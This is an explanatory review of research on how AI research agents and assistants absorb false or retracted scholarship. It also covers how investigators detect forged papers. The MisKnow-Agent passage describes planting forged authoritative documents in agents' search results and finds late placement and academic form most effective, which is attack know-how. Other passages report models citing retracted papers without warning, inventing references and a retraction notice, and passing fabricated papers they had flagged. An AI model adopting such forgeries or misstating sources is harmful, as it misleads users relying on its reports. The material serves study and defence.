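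The researchers also rewrote each prompt using ten kinds of bad argument, and these results are easier to interpret because the claims stayed the same. Eight of the ten lowered the rate at which models accepted the claim or left it about the same. Arguing that a claim is true because many people believe it cut the rate from 31.7% to 11.9%. An explicit argument, which the cold milk advice lacked, may make a model more suspicious, as a conspicuous citation seems to have done in some of Khurana and colleagues' tests.

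### One false document in a long research task

A research agent searches repeatedly, so it has as many chances to pick up a false claim as to correct one. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how often a false document determines the final report. They built MisKnow-Agent, a system that writes false documents to order, and used it on 100 research questions from an existing benchmark.

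For each question, the system first invented a specific false conclusion. One question asked how chemists should simulate an electric field around a catalyst when they don't know which way the molecule is facing. The system made up a new command in Gaussian, a well-known chemistry program, that supposedly solved the problem automatically. The researchers confirmed that all 100 conclusions were false by checking them against authoritative records.

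The system then wrote up each conclusion in four styles (paper, news article, blog and post) and attributed the documents to institutions at three levels of authority. In the Gaussian example, the sources included an invented "MIT Quantum Simulation Center" at the high level, a regional research centre in China at the medium level, and a forum for enthusiasts of the software at the low level. The instructions required equally good writing at every level, so the levels differed mainly in the publisher's name, web address and type of outlet. After filtering, 5,933 documents remained.

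Zhu and colleagues put the documents only into their agents' search results, to avoid polluting the real web. They tested two open-source agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different language models. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own, not if it merely mentioned or disputed it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, one of the three models, did the scoring and agreed with human reviewers on 99.7% of 300 reports. This measure of adoption is much easier to interpret than AuthorityBench's hallucination label, because a report that raised justified doubts wouldn't count against the agent.

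None of the reports reached the false conclusions without planted documents, but on average 54.7% did when one was available. Adding more made little difference. The rate peaked at 61.0% with three documents and was 58.3% with five.

That doesn't necessarily conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that repetition changes a model's choice. Their models had to choose between two directly conflicting answers, so a second copy of one could change which they chose. Many of Zhu and colleagues' false conclusions concerned things that don't exist, such as the Gaussian command, and few genuine pages would have contradicted them. As with the concept that Liu and colleagues invented, one document was often enough because there was little evidence against it.

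The 54.7% also doesn't measure the chance that a forgery on the open web will fool an agent, because the researchers placed the documents where the agents' searches could find them. For one set of results, they separated retrieval from adoption. DeerFlow running on DeepSeek-V4 Pro retrieved a planted document for 96% of the questions and adopted the false conclusion in 67.7% of those cases, or 65% of all questions. On the real web, the retrieval rate would usually be much lower. The adoption rate is the better measure of how an agent treats a forgery it has found.

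The document's apparent source made a clear difference. Zhu and colleagues also tested Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent. They couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as files and left its web search on.

| Planted documents | Six open-source set-ups, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
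| Paper, low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high authority | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high authority | 44.0% | 34% |
| Post, high authority | 37.5% | 28% |

These results used up to three documents per question. With only one, Gemini's rate for high-authority papers was 27%.

Papers did best in every set-up and posts did worst. But the papers were also longer and contained more methods and figures, while the posts gave the same conclusion in a few lines. Part of the 23.5-point gap between papers and posts may therefore come from detail. Isolating the effect of academic form would have required posts as long and as detailed as the papers.

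The comparison between authority levels is fairer because the documents were meant to be equally well written. The gap averaged 14.8 points for the open-source agents and was 46 points for Gemini. But the low-authority documents also had academic credentials. In the paper's published example, every version of the Gaussian story included the claim that a 2025 review in Nature Catalysis had endorsed the command. That may be one reason the open-source agents still adopted nearly half of the conclusions from low-authority sources.

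### Why authority mattered and journal prestige didn't

Zhu and colleagues found that authority made agents more likely to accept a false conclusion, but Khurana and colleagues found that a journal's prestige made no difference. Both results can be right because the studies compared different kinds of sources. Even the lowest tier in AuthorityBench consisted of named publications in a scholarly-looking citation, whereas the lowest level in MisKnow-Agent was a hobbyists' forum. Models may treat an institute differently from a forum but treat good and poor journals much the same. This fits Schuster and colleagues' finding that changing the type of source had a large effect, while adding an academic title to a person's name had a small one.

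The models also had different amounts of other evidence. Many AuthorityBench claims came from exam questions and Wikipedia, so a model could often judge them from what it had learned in training, and the journal's name added little. An agent reading about a new Gaussian command has no such knowledge. In Song and colleagues' experiment with missing prices, agents likewise relied less on the source's name once they had the relevant fact.

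A third difference helps explain why journal names did influence the models in Khan and colleagues' study. Those models had to choose between two equivalent papers, so even a slight preference could decide the outcome. Each AuthorityBench prompt contained only one citation. Half of those citations also came from the wrong field, and Khan and colleagues found that a famous name often loses its advantage outside its own field.

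No study has tested these explanations together. A test would require agents to read the same false paper attributed to a leading journal, a minor journal and a forum, each time both alone and beside a competing paper. Current evidence suggests that, at least once an agent is reading a document, a forger gains more from making it look like research than from attributing it to a better journal. A famous journal may still make the agent more likely to select the document.

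### When the agent finds the document

The order of an agent's search results hardly affected whether it accepted a false conclusion. Zhu and colleagues placed the planted documents at the top, at the bottom or in between, and the agent adopted the false conclusion 64.5% to 66.2% of the time. Order should make little difference when an agent reads all ten results on a page.

Timing mattered far more. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they could turn up in later searches, and 85.5% when the researchers added them to the results of the last search, just before the agent wrote its report.

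Some of this jump may come from exposure alone. Planted documents were certain to appear at the end of the research, where the researchers added them directly, but appeared in the middle only if they were relevant to the agent's query. However, documents planted in the first search were also certain to appear, and the rate there was less than half the rate at the end. It is more likely that when the agent saw the false claim earlier, its later searches gave it time to find better evidence or to lose track of the claim among everything else it read.

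WebThinker breaks a question into smaller ones and condenses what it reads, while DeerFlow passes documents on more directly. When documents with false conclusions arrived at the start, WebThinker adopted 27.7% of those conclusions, compared with 53.3% for DeerFlow. When the documents arrived at the end, WebThinker's rate was 87.7%, slightly higher than DeerFlow's. Its early advantage evidently came from the work it did after reading the documents, rather than from being better at recognising bad sources.

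Using a more capable model didn't reliably help. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored highest of the three on a general intelligence index but also had the highest adoption rate in WebThinker. Khurana and colleagues also found that the more capable models they tested were no safer than the others.

### Rejected alone, accepted in a report

The models that adopted these conclusions had already rejected the documents behind them. While building the collection, Zhu and colleagues gave each document to five models with web search and asked whether its central claim was real. If any model answered yes, the system rewrote the document and tested it again. Only documents that all five rejected stayed in the collection. Three of the five were the models that later ran inside DeerFlow and WebThinker.

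The 100% rejection rate doesn't mean that models can spot every false document, because the researchers threw out or rewrote any that fooled a verifier. But this selection establishes that the agents' failures weren't due to a lack of ability. DeepSeek-V4 Pro could work out that a document was false when asked to check it. When it was answering a chemistry question, it had no instruction to check, and the document was one of many sources that seemed helpful.

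Zhu and colleagues tried two ways of getting agents to use that ability, both on DeerFlow. The first was an instruction, added to the user's question, to treat retrieved information as unverified. The agent was to rely on an important claim only if a primary source or several independent, reliable sources supported it, and to qualify or leave out claims with weak support.

In the second defence, another agent running on the same model checked the report after it was written. This agent picked out the claims the conclusion depended on and searched for evidence on each. It kept the claims with support, corrected those the evidence contradicted, and qualified or removed the rest.

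| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion (range over three models) |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37–57% |
| Check after the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Results within these ranges differed greatly between models. Using both defences gave the best result for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, the least capable of the three, 62% of reports still contained the false conclusion with both defences, slightly more than with either defence alone.

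The checking agent searched the same sources as the first agent, including the planted documents, which seriously limited its ability to catch the forgery. It could look up the Gaussian command, find the fake paper again and conclude that the claim had support. This setup was realistic, since a checker searching the web can find the same forgery. The instruction has a similar weakness, because three planted documents carried the names of different institutions and an agent could easily mistake them for the independent sources that the instruction requires.

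Both defences prompted the agent to look for more evidence about the claim, but not specifically to check whether the "MIT Quantum Simulation Center" existed or whether Nature Catalysis had published the review.

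## Can models recognise a retracted, fake or mill-made paper?

Models can recognise some bad papers, mostly when they look up a paper's status. Without a search, they have to rely on what they remember from training or judge the work from its text. They remember even famous retractions poorly, and their judgements of the text are erratic. Searching works much better, but only if the assistant does it without being asked and tells the user the result. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, models rejected false documents when told to check them but adopted the same documents' conclusions when writing reports.

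### Remembering a retraction

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested memory alone by using three models that anyone can download and run offline. The test included 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention on social media. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave the models each article's title and abstract and asked whether the article was retracted.

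GPT-OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). In the other 82 to 88% of cases, they misclassified the article as not retracted. These were famous cases, so the models would probably do worse on ordinary ones.

All three models recognised the same 14 articles, when unrelated answers would have overlapped on about 0.5, so they did retain some information. But the reasons they gave for a retraction were usually vague or wrong. Gemma 3, for example, attributed a superconductivity paper's retraction to data fabrication and problems with reproducing the data. According to the official notice, the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

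A retraction is hard to learn from training text because the notice is often a separate document, published after the paper has spread. By then the web may contain preprint copies, news stories and citing papers that don't mention it. In training text, the rest of the paper normally follows the abstract, so a model gets little practice in connecting the abstract with a notice that came out years later. Thelwall suggests that models either forget most retractions or store them but don't retrieve them when given a title and abstract. Publishers also label problem papers inconsistently, using terms such as "erratum" and "expression of concern" as well as "retracted", as MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) points out.

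Many of the wrong answers stated that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction. This suggests that the models treated the question as being only about the text provided and did not attempt to recall whether the paper had been retracted.

Thelwall also asked the models about 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted. Given the full texts, the models falsely claimed a retraction 55 times, or in 0.11% of their usable answers, though nearly half of the runs gave no usable answer. One model invented a complete retraction notice, with the wrong journal and a list of earlier publications that the authors had supposedly copied from. A model that always answered "no" would make no false claims at all, so the low error rate alone does not show that the models can recognise retractions.

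False claims were far more common in a test that involved a notorious author. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues asked 21 chatbots to pick out the retracted papers from a list of 132 references. The list contained 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who has the most retractions in Retraction Watch's ranking of researchers, and 50 of his papers that had not been retracted. The remaining 32 were by other researchers named J. Boldt.

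On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's other papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the namesakes' papers, which suggests the chatbots were judging partly by the author's reputation. When the team repeated the test with seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers had changed to advice such as "worth double-checking", which doesn't tell the user whether a paper has been retracted.

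### Using retracted papers without a warning

Most users don't ask whether a paper has been retracted, so it matters whether an assistant tells them without being asked. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 widely discussed papers, 30 times each. Journals had retracted 173 of the papers, and there were other concerns about the rest. ChatGPT didn't mention a retraction or a relevant error in any of its 6,510 reports, and it gave 190 of the papers relatively high scores ("world leading", "internationally excellent" or close to it).

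That experiment couldn't show whether the model had forgotten the retractions or simply hadn't mentioned them. Thelwall's later test is evidence for forgetting, although that test used different models.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested models with questions based on the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers. A typical question asked which study had concluded that a certain treatment might help against a brain cancer. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 69 and DeepSeek-V3 only one. For 84 of the 93 questions, at least one model used a retracted paper.

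The questions asked for a particular study, so finding the retracted paper was usually correct, and the 84 shouldn't be read as 84 mistakes. The mistake was presenting the paper without a warning. ChatGPT warned the user in 46 or 47 answers (the paper gives both figures), which leaves about 27 without a warning. Grok gave no warning in 37. DeepSeek's count was low because it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers, not because it was cautious. None of the models labelled any of 20 sound comparison papers as retracted.

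ChatGPT and Grok did much better here than the offline models in Thelwall's memory test. Web searches may explain part of the difference, but Yao and colleagues didn't separate what the models remembered from what they looked up.

### Looking up a paper's status

Literature-search tools can check a retraction database before they answer, and this helps. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four tools questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. None of the answers mentioned a retraction.

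| Tool | Retraction data, according to its developer | Retracted papers cited, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | From publishers, data aggregators, web crawling and Retraction Watch, added after the June test | 18 in June, 5 in August |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | No automatic detection or removal | 17 |
| Perplexity | No details given | 11 |
| Elicit | Removes papers that the index OpenAlex marks as retracted | 5 |

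The drop in Consensus's count from 18 to five is the best evidence in the table, because the same tool was tested on the same papers before and after it got the data. Five papers still got through, and Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, doesn't call its database comprehensive, since people have to compile it by hand.

Tools made for researchers were no safer than general chatbots in a larger comparison from the same summer. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on the ten most cited retracted papers and five recent retractions. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the retracted paper, then whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 handled all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 papers, and Claude did so for seven.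 Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, all sold as research tools, did so for none.

Labenbacher and colleagues think the research tools may rely on their own databases, which developers don't regularly update from sources such as PubMed. The version of Consensus they tested dates from July 2025, so it may not have had the new retraction data. Under the strict scoring, a tool that called a paper "heavily criticised" without saying it was retracted got no credit. But a tool could pass the first two questions by leaving the paper out, even if the tool had never indexed that paper. Repeating a question often changed the result. For Consensus, a quarter of the answers received a different mark the second time.

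A tool can have data showing that a paper was retracted and still fail to warn the user. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, compared how several tools handled a famous retracted paper and an obscure one. Ai2's tool explained the criticism and retraction of the famous paper but summarised the obscure one without a warning. Tay suspects that the tool relied on discussion of the study in later papers, and nobody had written about the obscure retraction in a journal. Another tool, Undermind, caught only the obscure retraction, because only that paper's record had "RETRACTED" in its title.

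The citation index scite marked the famous paper as retracted, but its assistant summarised the paper without saying so. Scopus AI avoids this problem by filtering retracted papers out of its results. This works well for someone looking for evidence on a topic, but a user who asks about a particular paper needs to be told about the retraction. The deep research modes of OpenAI and Gemini, which search the open web, identified both retractions. For the obscure paper, they found a post on Retraction Watch.

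Models can also fail to flag a retraction when a user uploads the paper. Tay gave OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM a PDF of the retracted paper and asked for a summary. None warned him, even when the copy had "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages. NotebookLM works only from the files a user provides, but o3 could have searched the web. In Thelwall's memory test, the models usually noticed the word "RETRACTED" in a title when asked directly about retraction. A model may therefore read the warning but leave it out of a summary because nobody asked about it.

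These comparisons all used 2025 versions of the assistants, mostly free ones, so their scores shouldn't be applied to the assistants available at the end of 2026. Newer assistants may search more often and pass on more warnings. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) calls on developers to score AI research systems on whether they use retracted papers without flagging them.

### Judging the paper itself

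If nobody has caught a fake, there is no retraction to look up, so a model has to find something wrong with the paper itself. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BadScientist*. They had GPT-5 write AI research papers with invented experiments, then had three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) review them. To set a realistic pass mark, they first had the models score 200 real submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They then chose the mark that would accept about 32% of papers, the conference's own acceptance rate.

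The AI reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how GPT-5 had presented the results. The fakes did at least as well as genuine submissions. The reviewers accepted up to 82% of the fakes when the pass mark was lowered slightly, to the score at which a human reviewer is equally likely to accept or reject a paper.

The reviewer models often flagged integrity concerns in a paper but still gave it a passing score. At least one of the three flagged such a concern in 31% to 52% of the fabricated papers, and o3 gave passing scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged. Telling the models to look for fabrication as part of the review increased the share of papers with a warning from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%.

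Jiang and colleagues also asked the models to sort 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. Their accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, when guessing would have scored 50%. The best model, o3, caught 82% of the fakes but also flagged 45% of the genuine papers. When it had to detect fabrication without writing a review, o3 caught 98% of the fakes and flagged 84% of the genuine papers. GPT-4.1 flagged no papers, real or fake, when it also had to write a review. The models differed more in how readily they called a paper fabricated than in how well they could tell fake papers from real ones.

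When asked to find mistakes, models instead reported too many. Thelwall asked the three offline models whether ordinary published papers contained "clear errors" in their methods. Gemma 3 reported such errors in at least 97% of the papers from each journal, and GPT-OSS reported them in 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. A manual check of 30 articles found only two plausible cases. The other claims were wrong or concerned trivial slips, such as a missing decimal point. A user could therefore get approval or criticism of the same paper depending on how they worded the request.

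The reviewers in BadScientist saw only the manuscript, so some of the fraud may have been impossible to detect. Someone who invents an experiment can make all its numbers agree, leaving nothing in the text to contradict them. A human reviewer with the same manuscript might also miss the fraud, but the study didn't include human reviewers for comparison.

Later models can find planted mistakes in genuine papers, but some are much better at it than others. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested twelve AI review systems on 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning, with 357 errors inserted. Three leading models with the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found, so it is hard to say how well current models do in general.

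One of the systems, SKEPTHICAL, had to look up the papers' citations. In astrophysics, it caught far more citation errors than any other system, but in machine learning it did about as well as the best single model. The researchers think the models already had more information about the machine-learning literature. Both results are encouraging for checks on references. They are weaker evidence that models can detect fraud, because an error planted in a sound paper usually conflicts with something else in the paper or in the literature, while a fabricated study may not.

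Detecting AI-written text doesn't solve the problem either. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) notes that such detectors can be less accurate in unfamiliar fields and after a person has edited the text. Honest authors also use AI to improve their English, and many paper mill papers predate chatbots.

### Does a trained classifier learn fraud or reputation?

Developers can also train a model on known bad papers. For *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) collected 12,192 biomedical articles from PubMed, about a quarter of them retracted. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to use an article's title, abstract, authors, affiliations and journal to predict whether it had been retracted. They also gave the model labels for the standing of the authors (by h-index), their institutions (by average citations) and the journal (by rank).

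Pub-Guard-LLM, a model trained to detect retracted papers, averaged an F1 score of 76.2 out of 100 over five test sets. The F1 score combines the share of retracted papers a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A program that flagged every paper would average about 47. Models of up to 13 billion parameters that hadn't been trained for the task scored between 17 and 49, partly because they tended to call every paper sound. Much larger current models might do better.

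Without the reputation labels, Pub-Guard-LLM's score fell from 76.2 to 66.5, so the title, abstract and names contain useful information, but reputation accounts for a good part of the result. When a lookup found no reputation data, the researchers entered "null" and found that even this improved the predictions. A journal that has lost its impact factor because of paper mills might also come up as "null", in which case the model would be relying on a scandal that others had already uncovered.

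Chen and colleagues tested how much the model relied on reputation by comparing its predictions for articles with similar titles and abstracts but different reputation labels. They detected bias against low-ranked journals in 46.1% of 2,192 test cases, against low-ranked institutions in 12.9% and against little-known authors in 7.6%. Some of this may reflect real differences, since a weak journal may publish more papers that deserve retraction. But the model would overestimate the risk of a sound paper in a minor journal and underestimate that of a fake in a famous one. A paper from a hijacked journal could also benefit from the genuine journal's rank.

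The team then tried to make the model ignore reputation. They copied training papers and reversed one reputation label in each copy, leaving the text and the correct answer unchanged. After further training, the number of detected bias cases fell from 1,489 to 1,070, but the F1 score fell to 69.0, not far above the version with no reputation labels. A debate between copies of the model worked better. One argued that the paper was sound, another that it should be retracted, and a third decided. This left 1,035 bias cases and an F1 score of 73.5, although bias against low-ranked institutions and little-known authors increased.

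A classifier could also learn shortcuts other than reputation. Retractions cluster in certain subjects, such as microRNAs and cancer, and at publishers that have investigated their own papers, such as Hindawi. A model trained on retractions may learn which subjects and publishers have come under scrutiny, and may associate fraud with the countries where many authors of retracted papers work. The labels are also imperfect, since some retractions are for honest errors and some papers labelled as sound are undetected frauds.

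Pub-Guard-LLM did well on four types of cancer left out of its training data, so it hadn't just memorised the names of diseases. But paper mills use similar templates for different cancers, and three of the four test sets contained a much higher share of retracted papers than the training set, which makes a high F1 score easier to reach. A better test would pair each retracted paper with a sound one from the same journal, year, country and subject, so that the model would have to use other features to tell them apart.

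Pub-Guard-LLM's written explanations don't reliably show why it flagged a paper. To create training examples, Chen and colleagues told a larger model which papers were retracted and instructed it to make "a firm case" for the retraction. Pub-Guard-LLM learned to write the same way. It can therefore produce a convincing criticism of a paper's methods even if it flagged the paper because of the journal's rank.

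## How do investigators detect forged scholarship?

Investigators usually look for a specific trace of forgery, such as an odd phrase from rewriting software, a reference to a source that doesn't exist, or an average that no set of answers could produce. Software searches millions of papers for such traces, and a person then reads the papers it flags.

Recall and precision measure how well such a check works. Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of fake items that the check catches. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Precision falls when fakes are rare, so the precision measured in a test where half the items were fake doesn't apply to the ordinary literature.

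### Odd wording

Plagiarism detectors look for matching strings of words. To get past them, a plagiarist can run copied text through a "spinner", a program that swaps words for synonyms. It also replaces words in technical terms, so "random forest", a method in machine learning, can become "irregular timberland". Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) named these rewordings in *Tortured phrases*. Their examples include "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise" and "leftover vitality" for "remaining energy". They found the first ones by chance, then searched for other papers containing them and read those papers to find more. Researchers writing in a second language may produce clumsy sentences, but they normally know the standard terms of their own field, as Besançon (2025) points out in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*.

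Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, turned this into a routine search. The Problematic Paper Screener (2021) is a public website that uses "fingerprints", or search queries for known tortured phrases, to search Dimensions, a database that indexes the full text of papers. According to The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025), the search covers 130 million papers every week. Some queries allow gaps between words, such as a search for three words within a five-word window, as the Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. Others require two terms to both appear, such as "profound learning" and "deep learning", since an author who uses both has probably spun only part of the text. Volunteers then read the flagged papers and report real problems on PubPeer.

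The volunteers are essential because many fingerprints are also ordinary English. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* lists 6,545 tortured phrases and the number of papers each retrieves. "Brain organization", a mangled form of "neural network", retrieves 25,353 papers, but neuroscientists have good reason to use the phrase. One match therefore proves very little, though several in the same paper are much harder to explain. Besançon expected the Screener to flag an essay Besançon had written, because it quotes so many tortured phrases, and a person to clear it.

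In *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences*, Clausse, Badalova and colleagues (2025) report that by early 2025 the Screener had found tortured phrases in 18,582 documents, of which publishers had retracted about 2,900. Most came from science and engineering, so the team looked for more in the social sciences. They searched for names that no longer fit their abbreviations, such as "World Exchange Association (WTO)", and for 42 phrases already on the list. The searches returned 650 documents. The team dropped the irrelevant and inaccessible ones, read the rest, and found 26 with real problems.

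A search of a German social science repository produced even more false alarms. Software flagged 9,322 apparent mismatches between names and abbreviations, and most of the 5,048 that the team checked were harmless. For example, many authors translate the name of France's national research centre into English but keep its French initials, CNRS. The search found five more problematic documents.

Two programs with the same list of phrases can also disagree. *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, describes a version that reads a paper's text directly, so publishers can use it without a Dimensions subscription. On Hindawi papers from 2020 to 2022, it flagged only 58% of the papers the Screener had flagged. The team has checked 200 results so far. Both programs were right about 100 of them. Another 48 were false alarms,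 which the team traced to faults in the database's indexing and the Screener's queries. The new program missed the remaining 52, partly because it skips figures, tables and references.

Neither program can find a phrase that nobody has listed. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (Martel, Lentschat and Labbé, 2024) describes a program that looks for new ones. It hides one word at a time and uses SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, to predict the word from the rest of the sentence. If the model gives the real word a very low probability, the program flags the whole phrase around it. The best version had a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.61. In a text with 100 tortured phrases, it would catch 87 and also flag about 55 normal phrases. It caught "width and profundity" but missed "convoluted neural system" and wrongly flagged "brain tumor". The program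 is accurate enough to suggest phrases for an expert to check, but its results alone don't justify accusing an author.

The same kind of search works much better on text from SCIgen, a joke program that fills fixed templates with computer science jargon. Hardly any human author would write that "four years of hard work were wasted on this project", so a match with a SCIgen template is strong evidence that the program wrote the text. Cabanac (2022), in *Decontamination of the scientific literature*, reports finding 262 papers from SCIgen and similar programs, 197 of which publishers had not retracted.

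Forgers can now reword a paragraph with a language model, which, unlike a spinner, can leave technical terms intact. This should make tortured phrases rarer in new papers. The Screener's growing total doesn't measure this change, because each new fingerprint also turns up old papers. Of the nearly 12,000 papers the Screener had flagged by October 2023, 1,278 had appeared that year, so forgers didn't stop using spinners as soon as chatbots arrived. Careless chatbot users leave other traces. Besançon mentions published papers containing "regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, which the authors had evidently copied along with the text. But a forger can find and remove such phrases by reading the manuscript once, and a mill can check its manuscripts against the Screener's public list.

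### A model trained on mill papers

Paper mills that reuse templates leave subtler patterns than tortured phrases. To detect these patterns, Scancar and colleagues trained a classifier for their BMJ study of cancer research. They trained it on 2,202 retracted papers that the Retraction Watch database attributes to paper mills and 2,202 papers that they presumed sound. The classifier used BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to score each sentence of a paper's title and abstract separately, then used the average score to decide whether to flag the paper.

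| Test set | Mill papers caught | Presumed sound papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers kept out of training | 239 of 276 (87%) | 263 of 275 (96%) |
| Papers that image specialists suspected | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 3,073 of 3,100 (99%) |

Overall accuracy was 91% on the first set and 93% on the second. The classifier also flagged about 72% of 873 cancer papers in which other researchers had found wrong gene sequences or misidentified cell lines. It had no information about those errors, so they are independent evidence, and its flags agree with them fairly well.

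The main weakness is how the team chose the sound papers. Nobody can certify thousands of papers as honest, so the team picked ones that were unlikely to come from mills. About a third of the sound papers used for training came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, another third came from four leading biology journals, and 28% were highly cited papers from Taiwan. Only 5% came from institutions in mainland China, all in the same four journals. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how often the classifier would flag an honest but unremarkable paper from a Chinese hospital. Across the whole cancer literature, the classifier flagged 36% of papers from China and 2% of those from the United States.

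Scancar and colleagues argue that the classifier is not biased toward flagging Chinese authors, partly because 90% of the mill papers it missed came from China. But Chinese papers made up 47% of the test papers, and mill papers made up half. Since few of the sound papers were Chinese, roughly nine in ten of the mill papers must have been. The classifier could therefore miss Chinese mill papers at the same rate as other mill papers and still flag honest Chinese work too often.

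The choice of sound papers also affects the estimate that 30% of flags would be wrong if one cancer paper in ten came from a mill. That estimate fits the first test, in which 96% of sound papers passed. With the 99% pass rate from the second test, only about 9% of flags would be wrong. Neither test used a random sample of ordinary papers.

Three journals from one large publisher now run the classifier on submissions. Editors never reject a paper because of the flag alone, and they don't tell authors about it, since a mill could use that information to adjust its templates. Mills will change their templates anyway, and the training data will lag behind because it consists of papers that publishers have already retracted.

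### References that lead nowhere

A reader can expose a fabricated reference by checking the journal issue where the paper should be. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes how Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, couldn't find two recent articles that a colleague had asked for. She looked up the journal issues and found different articles there.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, automated this kind of search with a program called CiteVerifier:

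1. It extracts the title, authors, venue and year of each reference from the paper's PDF.
2. It looks for the title among references it has already checked, then in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and in Google Scholar.
3. If it finds no match, it searches the open web.
4. If that fails too, a language model reads the original reference again, in case the first step garbled it, and the search starts over.
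5. It scores how closely the best match resembles the title, letter by letter. A score above 0.9 counts as valid, which allows for a difference of one or two words in a long title.

The program was very accurate on references that language models had written on request. Xu and colleagues checked 400 that it had marked as invalid, and 392 were invalid. They then ran it on 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530, which 16 research assistants spent about a month checking. Only 739 (29%) were invalid. Another 51% were real papers that the program had failed to find, and 19% were websites and other non-academic sources.

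Precision fell from 98% to 29% mainly because fakes were much rarer in the published papers. About half of the generated references were invalid, compared with one in 3,000 that the team confirmed in the published papers. With so few fakes to find, even a tiny error rate on the genuine references produced more false alarms than correct detections.

Of the 739 invalid references, 603 were untraceable. The other 136 were real works with serious errors. For example, one paper cited "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", but the real title is much longer and spells out the abbreviations.

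To estimate how many fakes the program had missed, Xu and colleagues checked 400 references that it had accepted and found no invalid ones. Even with none in 400, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%, or more than 16,000 of the 2.2 million references. The check therefore can't rule out that the program missed far more fakes than it found.

In one test, language models judged references too poorly to replace looking them up. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, with web search switched on. The models scored 38% on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

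In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) compared references from ten models with Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Each reference received up to 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year, and a total of 80 or more counted as a confirmed match. This threshold allows for small errors, but a reference with a real title, the right year and entirely invented authors also scores 80. CiteVerifier compares only titles, so it would accept that reference too.

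Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of the reference and needs no database. It measures 27 features, such as title length, the number of authors and whether there is a DOI. References without a confirmed match tended to have fewer authors, and only 5% used "et al.", compared with 22% of confirmed ones.

The classifier's AUC, or area under the curve, was 0.876. This is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unconfirmed reference a higher risk score than a randomly chosen confirmed one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. The AUC doesn't measure how many of the classifier's flags would be wrong, which depends on where the user sets the cut-off and how common fakes are. When Naser tested the classifier on a model left out of its training, the average AUC fell to 0.834, with a range from 0.672 to 0.916, so the classifier may work poorly on a new model.

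The labels are a bigger problem, because Naser counted every reference below 80 points as hallucinated. By the paper's own breakdown, 58.3% of these were probably real papers that narrowly missed the cut-off, another 31% were corrupted versions of real titles, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. The classifier may therefore have learned to detect untidy references more than invented papers. It could still help investigators decide which references to look up first, but its AUC shouldn't be read as a measure of how well it finds fakes.

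Asking several models the same question is another easy check. When only one of Naser's ten models named a paper, the databases confirmed it 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% when three or more named it. Models tend to agree on famous papers, so this check would also reject many genuine but obscure ones.

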